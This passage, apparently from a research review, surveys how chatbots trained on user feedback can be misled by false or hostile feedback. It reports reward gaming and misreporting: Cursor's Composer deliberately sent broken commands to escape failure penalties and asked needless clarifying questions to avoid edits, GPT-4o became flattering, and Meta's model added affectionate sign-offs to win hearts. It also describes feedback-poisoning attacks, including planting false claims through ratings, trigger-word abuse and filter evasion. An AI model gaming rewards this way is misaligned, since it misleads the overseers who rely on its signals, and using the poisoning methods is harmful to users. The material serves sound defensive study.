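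Lazy trolls, who mostly answer at random, are harder to deal with because random answers don't help separate trolls from honest users. When 90% of users were trolls who answered at random 95% of the time, latent class analysis was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than the majority vote. The majority vote would label about 63% of utterances correctly, while calling every utterance safe would be right 70% of the time when 30% of utterances are unsafe.

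The method can't tell which group is safe because of the mirror-image problem, so Ilagan assumes that the larger group is safe. If most of the utterances were unsafe, a result that is 98% right would instead be 98% wrong.

The assumption that the larger group is good is reasonable for all the replies a decent chatbot writes, but less so for the ones users dispute. In the BlenderBot 3 data, crowdworkers judged 53% of the replies that users marked as nonsensical to be good, but only 38% of those marked as off topic. The assumption would therefore have been right for replies marked as nonsensical but wrong for those marked as off topic.

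The method also requires a lot from users. Each user in the experiment labelled about 20 utterances, five times as many as cross-validation would have required, and some of those utterances might come from other people's private chats. The method needs at least twice as many utterances as users, and every user must have given both labels at least once, which excludes someone like Ruth, who writes only when something is wrong. Ilagan did not directly compare the method with cross-validation.

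### Language models as learners and filters

More recent studies apply these ideas to current language models, but with real annotators or well-meaning simulated users instead of trolls. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's method to preference tuning. They used about 10,500 pairwise comparisons of answers, made by 227 annotators, to estimate how often each annotator chose the truly better answer or correctly called a tie. The average was 65%. They then inferred which answer in each pair was better and trained more strongly on pairs where reliable annotators agreed.

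On a set of difficult user requests, Llama-3-8B won 43.7% of comparisons against an older GPT-4 model after ordinary preference tuning and 46.6% after tuning with Huang and colleagues' method. Without the reliability estimates, the share fell to 42.5%, so they seem to matter. For a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B, the method lowered the share slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. The method also improved several results on a second dataset that didn't record who had made each judgment, so a judgment's position in the list stood in for the annotator. Some of the benefit may therefore come from dropping contested pairs rather than from knowing which annotators to trust. On the first dataset, the share of pairs that the method counted as ties, and so left out of training, rose from 12% to 29%.

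The annotators with the lowest scores had mostly labelled very few pairs, so the estimates for them were unreliable. Nearly everyone who uses a deployed chatbot gives similarly little feedback, so a filter that treated low scorers as trolls would exclude many newcomers.

Ju and colleagues trained their classifier once and did not test what happens when a model keeps learning from feedback it has filtered. Kongsilp tested this by applying the nightly training described earlier to a small language model that shopped for simulated users in an online store. A second, fixed language model read the users' reactions and decided which attempts to train on. Unlike the customers in the customer-service test, these users knew whether the model had done the task, but they were often polite about failures.

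That politeness ruined some of the runs. An early version of the reader classified "thank you so much for trying" as praise. In three of five runs, the shopping model learned from one to three failures mislabeled this way on the first night. It stopped buying anything, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 out of 100 and stayed there. A single mistaken lesson has a large effect when a night's training contains only a few.

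Kongsilp then built a reader that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. The improvement is partly fitted to the test, because the new reader's instructions included an example almost identical to one of the reactions the earlier version had misread.

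With the stricter reader, four of five runs scored 53–60 after two weeks, close to the 63 of runs that learned from the true outcomes. By day 60 those four had fallen to 9–22, while the runs with true outcomes still scored 62. Kongsilp leaves the cause open. The stricter reader let through only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20. This shortage is an obvious possible cause, though some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer lessons.

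A larger reader would not necessarily solve the problem. Kongsilp used a model about 50 times as large to label the reader's training examples. That model mistook half of the sarcastic reactions and half of the politely unhappy ones for approval, even though it had written them.

### From safety labels to factual claims

A current language model would probably do much better than Ju and colleagues' classifier against gaslight trolls. It can already recognise veiled insults from its training, so it can check users' labels against a classification that doesn't depend on them. It would not have this advantage when users correct it about a dose limit that changed after its training.

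Cross-validation has a deeper problem with facts. It works for safety labels because utterances resemble each other, so labels for some help to predict the rest. But the limit for one medicine can't be worked out from the limits for others. A classifier trained on everyone else's corrections would have no basis for preferring Ruth's 30 mg to Karl's 60 mg, so the check on each label, which helped a lot in SafetyMix, would not help here.

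Reversing a liar's answers also works less well when there are more than two possible answers. The system can conclude that an utterance is unsafe if a diligent troll labels it safe, but if the troll writes that the limit is 60 mg, the system can conclude only that it is some other figure. The system could ask other users whether the limit is 60 mg, but most of them would be guessing or repeating an old leaflet.

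The user's record does carry over, because bad behaviour seems to cluster in certain users, as it did in the BlenderBot 3 conversations. But the simulations make such users easy to find, because most of the simulated trolls give false labels at least 40% of the time. A troll might instead lie about one claim in ten, while a helper is mistaken about one in twenty. Over ten claims, the troll would then have a 65% chance of making at least one false claim and the helper a 40% chance, so a single false claim would hardly distinguish them. To tell them apart with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other, the system would need to know the truth about nearly 300 claims from each user.

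## Experiments that train models on partly false feedback

No filter catches all false feedback, so some will reach any model that learns from its users. How much damage it does depends on how the developers use the feedback. Some researchers have trained language models directly on ratings or messages, some of which were false or abusive. Others first had a model compare users' comments with other evidence, and saw much less harm.

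### Planting a claim through ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether someone with only an ordinary user's access could teach a model something false. Their simulated attacker wrote prompts and rated the replies, which always came from the model. The researchers mixed these ratings with a public set of ordinary feedback and trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on the mixture. Most runs used KTO, a form of preference tuning that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

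Some of the false statements described an animal that does not exist. Before training, the model chose the false description in 5% of two-option questions. After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them false, it chose the false description in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60%, so developers who relied on such tests would not have noticed the change.

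The researchers also planted false financial news, such as a sudden fall in a stock index. The model was already unreliable on this subject, and training raised the rate at which it chose the false headline from 34% to 81%. When Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of false and honest feedback separately, success depended mainly on the number of false examples and much less on their share. A hundred false examples were enough for a statistically significant effect, and one person could submit that many ratings in an afternoon. With 10,000 honest examples added, so that only about 1% of the feedback was false, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time.

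The honest feedback offered so little protection because it concerned other subjects. Every false example pushed the model towards the same claim, and no other feedback contradicted it. In a deployed chatbot, other people would ask about the same stock index, and some of them would reject the false headline. The experiment is therefore closer to the case where Karl rates answers about a rare medicine and may be the only person giving feedback. On a common medicine, other users' honest ratings would counteract his, but they would also counteract Ruth's for as long as most users believe in the old 40 mg limit.

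### From multiple choice to open answers

Training a model to pick a false statement from two options is much easier than training it to produce one on its own. The table shows both results for training sets of 2,000 examples, 200 of them false. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a form of preference tuning that trains a model on pairs of answers.

| False content | Training method | Multiple choice | Open answers |
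|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | KTO | 51–65% | no clear effect |
| Invented animals | DPO | 11% | 5% |
| False financial news | KTO | 81% | no clear effect |
| Insecure program code | KTO | 53% | 60% |

Even when 2,000 of the 5,000 training examples were false, training did not change the model's open answers about the animals and the news. In a preliminary run where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were false, 16% of open answers contained false content. An attacker would need a great many ratings to reach even that rate.

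Insecure code was the exception, and Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the model already knew how to write the program insecurely, so training only had to make that more common, whereas nothing it had learned before supported an invented animal. By the same reasoning, a false dose limit would probably be easier to teach if the training text already contained it, perhaps as the limit for a different condition.

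Preference tuning can also change open-ended answers about invented animals. When the researchers themselves wrote training examples that paired plain questions with false answers, the model gave the false claim in 93% of open-ended answers and on 97% of multiple-choice questions. The ordinary user's attack was weaker because the feedback came from artificial conversations, and its effect carried over poorly to plain questions.

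Users who are sincerely mistaken do not face this limitation. If the chatbot sometimes answers a plain question with "60 mg" and people who misread the leaflet approve, their ratings pair the plain question with the false answer, much as the researchers' examples did. This can happen only if the chatbot makes the mistake first.

The results for DPO were much weaker. Hillel and colleagues call them comparable to those for KTO, but 11% is far below 51–65%. One possible reason lies in what DPO increases during training:

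margin = ln(new probability of preferred answer / old probability) − ln(new probability of rejected answer / old probability)

Suppose a model answers 40 mg with probability 0.90 and 60 mg with probability 0.01, and Karl's feedback marks 60 mg as the better answer. If training lowers the probability of 40 mg to 0.09 and leaves 60 mg at 0.01, the margin rises from 0 to 2.3. The model has learned the preference, but it still gives 60 mg only 1% of the time. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) offers a similar explanation for an experiment in which 10% of the pairs were false. Two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the training pairs but often did not produce such answers to new questions.

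*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons to a fixed collection may need a large number of them to mislead a model. The figures for KTO therefore should not be generalized to all preference tuning, although the proof does not make DPO safe, since one person can open many accounts. Hillel and colleagues also trained only small open models and could not test the safeguards of commercial developers.

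### An earlier risk: training on users' own words

Some older chatbots, such as Hancock and colleagues' small-talk bot, learned by imitating what users wrote. This gives an attacker more control than a rating button does, because the chatbot learns to imitate the attacker's own sentences. Users had already exploited Microsoft's chatbot Tay by talking to it, but the company published few technical details.

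In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect under controlled conditions. They trained two small chatbots on simulated conversations, in some of which an automated user wrote abuse. The attacker controlled only one side of those conversations and had no access to the training process. The table shows how often the chatbots later replied with abuse after the most effective attack in each case.

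| Conversations containing abuse | DD-BART, polite messages | BlenderBot, polite messages | DD-BART, abusive messages | BlenderBot, abusive messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 14% | 5% |
| 10% | 3% | 3% | 38% | 32% |
| 30% | 22% | 8% | 61% | 43% |

So polite users were fairly safe unless abuse was common in the training conversations. BlenderBot replied abusively to fewer polite messages, which Weeks and colleagues tentatively attribute to its earlier training on conversations chosen to show empathy and other good qualities. In another version of the attack, the abuse appeared mainly when a message contained a particular word. At the 30% level, DD-BART replied abusively to 90% of messages with that word but only 3% of other polite messages, so a test without the word would have missed most of the abuse.

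When 30% of conversations were affected, using a filter to remove abusive messages before training cut DD-BART's abusive replies to polite messages from 22% to zero. When the attacker disguised the abuse to get past such filters, 8% of replies were abusive despite the filter.

Weeks and colleagues used chatbots in place of human users, and both of the chatbots they trained are now very old. Their filter also had an easier task than a filter for false claims would have, because abuse is usually visible in the wording of a message. A false claim may differ from a true one only in a number, as with "the limit is 60 mg" and "the limit is 30 mg".

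### Turning a comment into a grading rubric

Developers can use a comment without assuming it is correct. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, tested one way to do this on DEAL, a collection of 4,200 office and research tasks for agents. In a typical task, the agent checks a paper's claims against its code or builds a workbook from several spreadsheets. It delivers one result and gets one piece of feedback, consisting of a score from 0 to 1 and a written comment.

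The method gets more out of that single piece of feedback by letting the agent practise:

1. The agent makes seven more attempts at the task in copies of the original workspace. The user does not see them.
2. A copy of the original model, which training never changes, reads the task, its files, the delivered result and the user's feedback. It then writes a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the work.
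3. The same unchanged model scores each of the seven attempts against the rubric, this time without seeing the user's feedback directly.
4. Training makes attempts with above-average scores more probable and those with below-average scores less probable.

Step 4 uses the following quantity, where the spread is the standard deviation of the seven scores:

advantage = (score of this attempt − average score of the seven) / spread of the scores

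This removes some of the harm a misleading comment can do. If the comment adds a criterion that every attempt fails, all seven scores and their spread shrink by the same proportion, so the advantages do not change. The formula does not protect against a criterion that good attempts fail and bad ones meet. Tan and colleagues prove that if the errors that differ between attempts never exceed ε, the highest-scoring attempt is at most 2ε worse than the best of the seven. With errors of up to 5 points, for example, it is at most 10 points worse.

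The main experiments trained a small version of Google's open model Gemma 4. After 1,800 research tasks with truthful feedback, its score on 200 new tasks rose from 21.3 to 41.2 out of 100. The model scored 37.0 when trained directly on the user's scores, without extra attempts, and 37.4 with a rubric written without any user feedback. Truthful feedback therefore added about four points to what the model learned from its own practice. The full procedure with truthful feedback took about a third longer than training directly on the scores.

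Tan and colleagues then had a simulated user write deliberately misleading comments on some tasks. They might give a wrong figure, reverse a ranking or demand the wrong kind of file. The table compares the results after 320 tasks and includes an early checkpoint from training with truthful feedback.

| Feedback used for the rubric | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| No training | 21.30 |
| No user feedback | 28.23 |
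| Truthful scores, no comments | 29.10 |
| Truthful scores, 80% of comments misleading | 28.95 |
| Truthful scores and comments (after 300 tasks) | 32.56 |

The agent did no worse with misleading comments than without user feedback. The difference between 28.95 and 28.23 is too small to show that such feedback helps, since two full runs that differed only in random seed and task order ended 0.6 points apart. But the misleading comments seem to have removed most of the benefit of truthful ones, and the result was almost the same as with numerical scores alone. Those scores stayed truthful throughout, whereas a real troll would presumably give false scores too.

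Tan and colleagues found a similar result when they examined 100 tasks more closely. They measured the correlation between the rubric's ranking of the seven attempts and the true ranking, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.82 with truthful feedback, 0.68 with no feedback and 0.67 with false feedback.

Truthful comments can correct a rubric that measures the wrong thing. In one task, the agent had to check whether code matched its description in a paper. The rubric written without feedback rewarded attempts that reported a match, so an attempt could lose points for correctly finding a mismatch. This rubric tended to rank better attempts lower, with a correlation of −0.50. With the user's comment, the model wrote criteria that rewarded an accurate comparison, and the correlation rose to 0.92.

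The task and its files also revealed that some instructions were false. One comment demanded a written report instead of a table and replaced a figure of 7.8% with an invented 12.5%, but the rubric still required the table and a check of the real figure. In another case, the task assigned rank 1 to the highest average, but the comment told the agent to assign it to the lowest. The model wrote the reversed order into one of its criteria, though the others remained correct. A model may therefore follow a false instruction even when it has the evidence to reject it.

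A larger model simulated all the users in these experiments. It had access to hidden grading criteria for each task, so its truthful feedback was probably much better informed than real users' feedback, since real users often cannot tell whether the work is right.

### Rewriting answers and filtering the rewrites

Jin and colleagues used real users' messages to ChatGPT but replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from Llama-3.1-8B, the model they wanted to train. The model rewrites its answers in response to users' follow-up messages and learns to prefer the rewrites to the originals. The researchers told it to respect safety guidelines even if the user suggested otherwise. The training data also included a short summary of the user's preferences, drawn from earlier conversations, so that the model could learn to adapt to different people.

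Before any rewriting, Jin and colleagues kept only users with at least three conversations and dropped those with more than 100, because programs often write the messages in such accounts. They also used a language model to pick out users who gave meaningful feedback. This filtering was much cruder than the methods tested on trolls, since it did not estimate how often each user was right.

They then filtered the rewrites with a reward model that took the user's preferences into account. To remove the effects of harmful follow-ups, they discarded any rewrite that scored lower than the original answer. They also required the original to be fairly long and reach a minimum score, and the rewrite to score at most one point higher. Short answers often come from unclear requests, and a large score gap can mean that the request had several possible readings.

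These rules could discard useful factual corrections. "The limit is 40 mg a day" would be too short for the length rule, whether the rewrite said 30 mg or 60 mg. A rewrite that fixed a serious error might also score more than one point higher than the original.

Filtering made a large difference to the overall result:

| Training on rewrites | Gain on requests from real users | Gain on standard tests |
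|---|---|---|
| Without quality filtering | 2.5 points | 3.3 points |
| With quality filtering | 23.4 points | 17.7 points |

Both columns are based on judgments by other language models, which compared the trained model's answers with reference answers. In a smaller check, ten people preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time.

Jin and colleagues list poor requests, harmful feedback, inconsistent feedback and unusual expectations among the problems in the data. The experiment switched off the quality filters together, so the gain from filtering does not measure how many false corrections the filters caught. The experiment also did not check whether individual facts in the answers were true.

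In another comparison, training raised the model's success rate on real users' requests from 32.5% to 46.3% even when the model wrote new answers without seeing the user's complaint or its own earlier answer. When it saw both, the rate reached 52.0%. On the standard tests, the users' feedback added only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Much of the improvement therefore came from choosing better answers, which the model could do without users' feedback.

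In an experiment on reasoning, Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed to the first wrong step in each of 10,000 faulty mathematical solutions, without supplying the correct step. Training on the rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The experiment shows that truthful corrections are useful even when they don't contain the answer. It did not test resistance to misleading corrections, because every complaint identified a real error.

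### Approval and independent evidence

These results probably differ mainly in what had to happen before feedback could change the model. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, approval was enough, so a thumbs-up for an invented animal counted as much as one for a real animal. Tan and colleagues let comments affect training only through criteria written by a model with access to the task and its files. In Jin and colleagues' work, a rewrite also had to satisfy a reward model that the user could not change.

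In a simpler experiment on memory, models needed evidence to check a user's claim against, both to accept true corrections and to reject false ones. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), language models had to recompute a total after a user claimed that part of the calculation was wrong. When the memory still held the source figures, two models gave the right total at least 99% of the time after true corrections and every time after false ones. When it held only an incomplete summary, they never gave the right total after either kind of correction.

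Some training methods avoid false ratings by not using ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a fixed rule scores the answers, as it can for many mathematical problems, an attacker has no preference labels to falsify. But a system trained this way also learns nothing from Ruth, and no fixed rule can determine this month's dose limit without access to the regulator's decision.

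A model's judgment of its own success is a poor substitute for outside evidence. In some of his shopping experiments, Kongsilp let the model being trained decide which of its attempts had succeeded. Its average score rose from about 13 to 55 in the first week, then fell to 27 by the end of the second. Runs trained on the true outcomes reached 62 in the first week and stayed there. The score still declined when the self-judging model also read the user's reaction, and five such runs that lasted a year ended with an average score of 5. Each night's training could change how the model judged as well as how it shopped, whereas Tan and colleagues kept the model that wrote and applied the rubric fixed.

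Keeping the judge fixed is not enough if it makes the wrong kind of mistakes, as happened when polite thanks ruined several of Kongsilp's other runs. Across 97 two-week runs with various judges, those with a higher share of failed attempts among the lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was strong, at −0.81, but it does not prove that the failures caused all of the difference.

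The comparison between Hillel's and Tan's results has other weaknesses. Hillel and colleagues repeated the same false claims many times and then asked the model about them. In Tan's test, the misleading comments contained different errors about different tasks, and the researchers measured average performance. Scattered errors may partly cancel out, and an average could fail to reveal a single false claim that the model had learned, just as the general knowledge test failed to reveal the invented animal. None of these researchers tested whether a rubric or a reward model would stop a coordinated campaign like the one in Hillel's experiment.

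Tan's misleading comments were also unusually easy to detect, because the simulated user had instructions to contradict the task or its evidence. A rubric based only on last year's leaflet would reward "40 mg" and mark both Ruth's and Karl's corrections as wrong. If the files included the regulator's new notice, the same procedure could accept Ruth's correction and reject Karl's.

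## What has been seen in deployed systems

Simulated users gave most of the misleading feedback in these experiments. Logs of real conversations show how people correct a model, and a few companies have described what happened when they trained models on their users' reactions. Very little of this evidence records whether the corrections were true.

### What users object to

People correct chatbots more than they used to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted 11 pieces of negative feedback in 100 conversations with Hancock and colleagues' 2019 small-talk bot, less than half the rate in the newer chats they read. Excluding opening requests, which cannot contain feedback, 36% of messages in WildChat are retries with feedback.

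Corrections are also common in work with agents. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,000 sessions, half from public collections and half from an in-house assistant. Users corrected the agent in 38.7% of the sessions where they wrote more than once. These sessions averaged 26 user messages. The table gives the causes of about 12,000 complaints, equal to roughly 4% of those messages.

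| Complaint | Number |
|---|---|
| The agent lost track of the context | about 7,000 |
| It took the wrong approach | about 2,100 |
| It used the wrong format | about 1,900 |
| It ignored an instruction | 714 |
| It made something up | 316 |

Only the last kind, less than 3% of the total, is mainly about facts. Most of the others are about what the user wanted, and users are usually right about that. But Lv and colleagues found corrections by searching for words that signal one, so they could have missed a message like Ruth's, which reports a new limit without calling the old one wrong. They also did not check whether the corrections were true.

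Conversations with deployed models contain many factual claims that users could correct. *WildClaims* (2025) extracted 121,905 of them from 3,000 WildChat conversations, or about 41 per conversation, and found them even when users only wanted help with creative writing or editing. It conservatively estimates that between 18% and 51% of conversations contain claims that need checking. Many of these claims are presumably true, but users may not notice the false ones, as with the 40 mg limit.

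### Whether users object more when the model is wrong

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) came closer to testing whether users are right. Huang selected WildChat replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. One language model judged whether the assistant's position was correct and whether the user pushed back in the next message, either by disputing the reply or by insisting on their own view. Huang also had GPT-6 Luna play the user and write its own version of the next message.

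The table shows how often each kind of user pushed back. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of an objection, which is the rate for incorrect positions divided by the rate for correct ones.

| User and situation | Assistant correct | Assistant incorrect | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user, challenged | 19.3% | 23.8% | 1.2 |
| Real user, endorsed | 7.2% | 12.2% | 1.7 |
| Simulated user, challenged | 21.1% | 48.8% | 2.3 |
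| Simulated user, endorsed | 16.2% | 58.1% | 3.6 |

Real users were affected more by whether the assistant agreed with them than by whether it was right. An objection that is 1.2 times as likely when the assistant is wrong as when it is right would raise the probability that the assistant is wrong from 10% to only 12%. The judge considered most of the assistant's positions correct, so well over half of the real objections were to positions the judge thought were right.

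These ratios probably understate how informative ordinary corrections are, because people who have taken a position have a reason to defend it. Ruth had no such stake in the dose limit. The judge also makes mistakes. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 150 of the challenges, its labels agreed only moderately with the first judge's, and the ratio for real users rose to 1.9. Huang had not planned this comparison and calls it exploratory.

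Experiments with simulated users, such as those described earlier, may overstate how well models learn from real users, because a simulated user who checks facts gives better feedback than many real people would. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user then restated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, pointed out its flaw. Telling Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown reduced the gap between its reactions to correct and incorrect positions from 41 to 31 percentage points.

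### Whether real feedback improves a model

Researchers disagree about how useful this feedback is for training. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback from a million conversations, with roughly 15 complaints for every piece of praise. They trained three models on about 8,400 replies that users had praised. A human rater preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' answers in 69–82% of comparisons. But the original models had never learned to act as assistants, so training on any decent chat replies might have produced part of the gain.

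Liu and colleagues made a more demanding comparison. They had GPT-4o mini write new answers to old requests and trained two small models to imitate those answers. For requests that had led to complaints, they tried both answers written after GPT-4o mini saw the complaint and answers written without it. The table gives the results for requests from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions, and WildBench has longer, more complicated requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

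| Answers used for training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To disputed requests, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To disputed requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions but hurt on the complicated ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints often express wishes that the original request left out. A model that learns to guess such wishes may follow precise instructions less closely.

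In their 2026 reply, Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the way researchers score the answers. A large model's revisions addressed the problem in a real complaint 70% of the time when it had not seen the complaint and 89% when it had. For a small model, the figures were 26% and 53%. The team also repeated the judging test described earlier, on cases where only the revision informed by feedback had fixed the problem. This time the stronger model chose that revision in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Tests that rely on such judges, as Liu's did, could therefore miss real improvements.

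This doesn't settle the disagreement, because another language model judged whether each revision had addressed the complaint. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with a human judge was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. Neither group checked whether the complaints were true.

Jin and colleagues found that training on conversations from 1,268 users improved their model more than training on a similar amount of data from ten users. Developers could therefore probably limit how much any one account contributes without losing much. This would restrict a user who gives misleading feedback, but only until that user opened more accounts.

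### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter in March 2016. On Tay's website, Microsoft promised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within a day Tay was posting racist messages. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", as eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported.

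Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that the chatbot then added the phrases to its vocabulary.

A program can repeat a phrase on command without learning anything, so those posts alone would not be a case of feedback poisoning. If the phrases also affected what Tay wrote to other people, users had caused a harmful shared update. eWeek reported that Tay went on to produce offensive conversations of its own, which suggests this happened, but Microsoft's statements don't confirm it. Tay is good evidence that strangers will coordinate against a public chatbot within hours, but much weaker evidence about what they can teach one. The attack was also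 easy to notice because anyone could recognise the abuse.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o became too flattering after an update in April 2025, without malicious users causing the problem. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update introduced thumbs ratings, changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

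A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had explained more simply that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the ratings, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

The ratings may have been sincere. When a user gives a thumbs-up because they enjoyed hearing that a risky business plan is brilliant, the rating accurately reflects what they liked, but training uses it as evidence that the answer was good.

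The checks before release failed partly because they relied on the same kind of approval. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people, and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. These measures were unlikely to expose a model that had learned to win approval. The automated tests also gave good results, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the users in the test liked it.

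The company finished the release on Friday, 25 April, and had noticed a problem by Sunday. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would test for flattery before each release, and that problems such as deception or made-up facts could block a release even if the A/B test went well. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' judgment, let some volunteers try new models early, and give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions.

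Measuring long-term satisfaction would help with the business plan, because the user eventually finds out the plan was bad. It would help less with the dose limit, because a patient who takes too much may never connect the symptoms with the chatbot's answer. None of the announced changes involves estimating which individual ratings were deserved.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imagined AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Two users who both rate only for truth may therefore rate the same answer differently.

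### Hearts at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts how likely a reply is to get a heart. They then trained a version of Llama on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and tested it on live users.

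With a small weight on hearts, the model received 9.7% more of them than a version trained without that reward. Tripling the weight raised the increase to 28%, but the model's helpfulness score fell further, and its safety score also fell. When optimized too strongly for hearts, models began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often give a heart when they say goodbye.

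Meta had little success screening this feedback. The reward model sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, but this made little difference. They did no major filtering, left hostile users' feedback in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it. That reward penalises harmful replies of the kinds its raters had labelled, and might not penalise a wrong dose limit. Han and colleagues recommend checking factual accuracy separately before a release.

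### Cursor's live training

Cursor can learn from what programmers do with its suggestions as well as from what they write. Its model Tab suggests code while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and zero for making no suggestion. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is

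0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A new version of Tab trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers thus accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

Composer does larger jobs, such as editing files and running commands. Jackson and colleagues describe a training cycle of about five hours in 2026:

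1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards.
2. Training adjusts all the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.
3. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench.
4. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting reactions to it.

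Training on user reactions quickly matters because they are most informative about the model version that users were reacting to. Training on reactions to an older version increases the risk of strengthening a habit after it has stopped being useful.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in users' projects rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The new version was 10.3% faster, which might by itself have made users happier. Users can also keep code with a security flaw they haven't noticed.

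Composer also learned to earn reward without helping. It works by sending commands to tools, for example to read a file. Cursor left examples with invalid commands out of the training data, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by sending broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Any filter on feedback carries a similar risk if the model's own output determines which examples are removed, because training can teach the model to get its failures removed.

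Composer also started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Under the simplified reward for Tab, an edit with a 10% chance of acceptance would have an expected reward of −0.15, so a question that scores zero would be the better choice, even if the user's request was clear. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward.

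Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in simulations, because real users are trying to get work done and will complain. That is plausible for broken commands and needless questions, which users can see, but less convincing for mistakes they can't see or, as with GPT-4o, behaviour they enjoy.

### What the companies leave out

These accounts describe how companies turn users' reactions into rewards, but none reports what share of users' corrections were true or how many true corrections a filter discarded. Companies have some reason not to describe their filters in detail, since doing so would help trolls get past them. They may also not know these figures, because finding them would require checking a large sample of corrections against reliable sources.

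None of these cases is a confirmed instance of poisoned feedback teaching a current product a false claim. Tay comes closest, but it is unclear how much it learned from its attackers. A successful attack could easily go undetected. As the LLM Hypnosis experiments showed, a single planted claim need not lower a model's general test scores, and users who noticed the false answer would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. A company that separates ratings from users' identities, as Anthropic does, would also have trouble tracing the claim to one person.

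For these reasons, even a complete lack of public reports would be only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Suppose that one successful attack in ten would become public. The chance of seeing no report is then 90% if there has been one successful attack and 100% if there has been none. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower their probability of an attack only from 50% to 47%.

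## Using trusted annotators to check users

A company could pay people to check some of its users' corrections and estimate what share are true. These trusted annotators could also measure how reliable particular users are, supply correct examples for training, or approve what the model learns from some users before it affects everyone. They can't check every message, so this approach depends heavily on how much the company can infer from a small number of checks.

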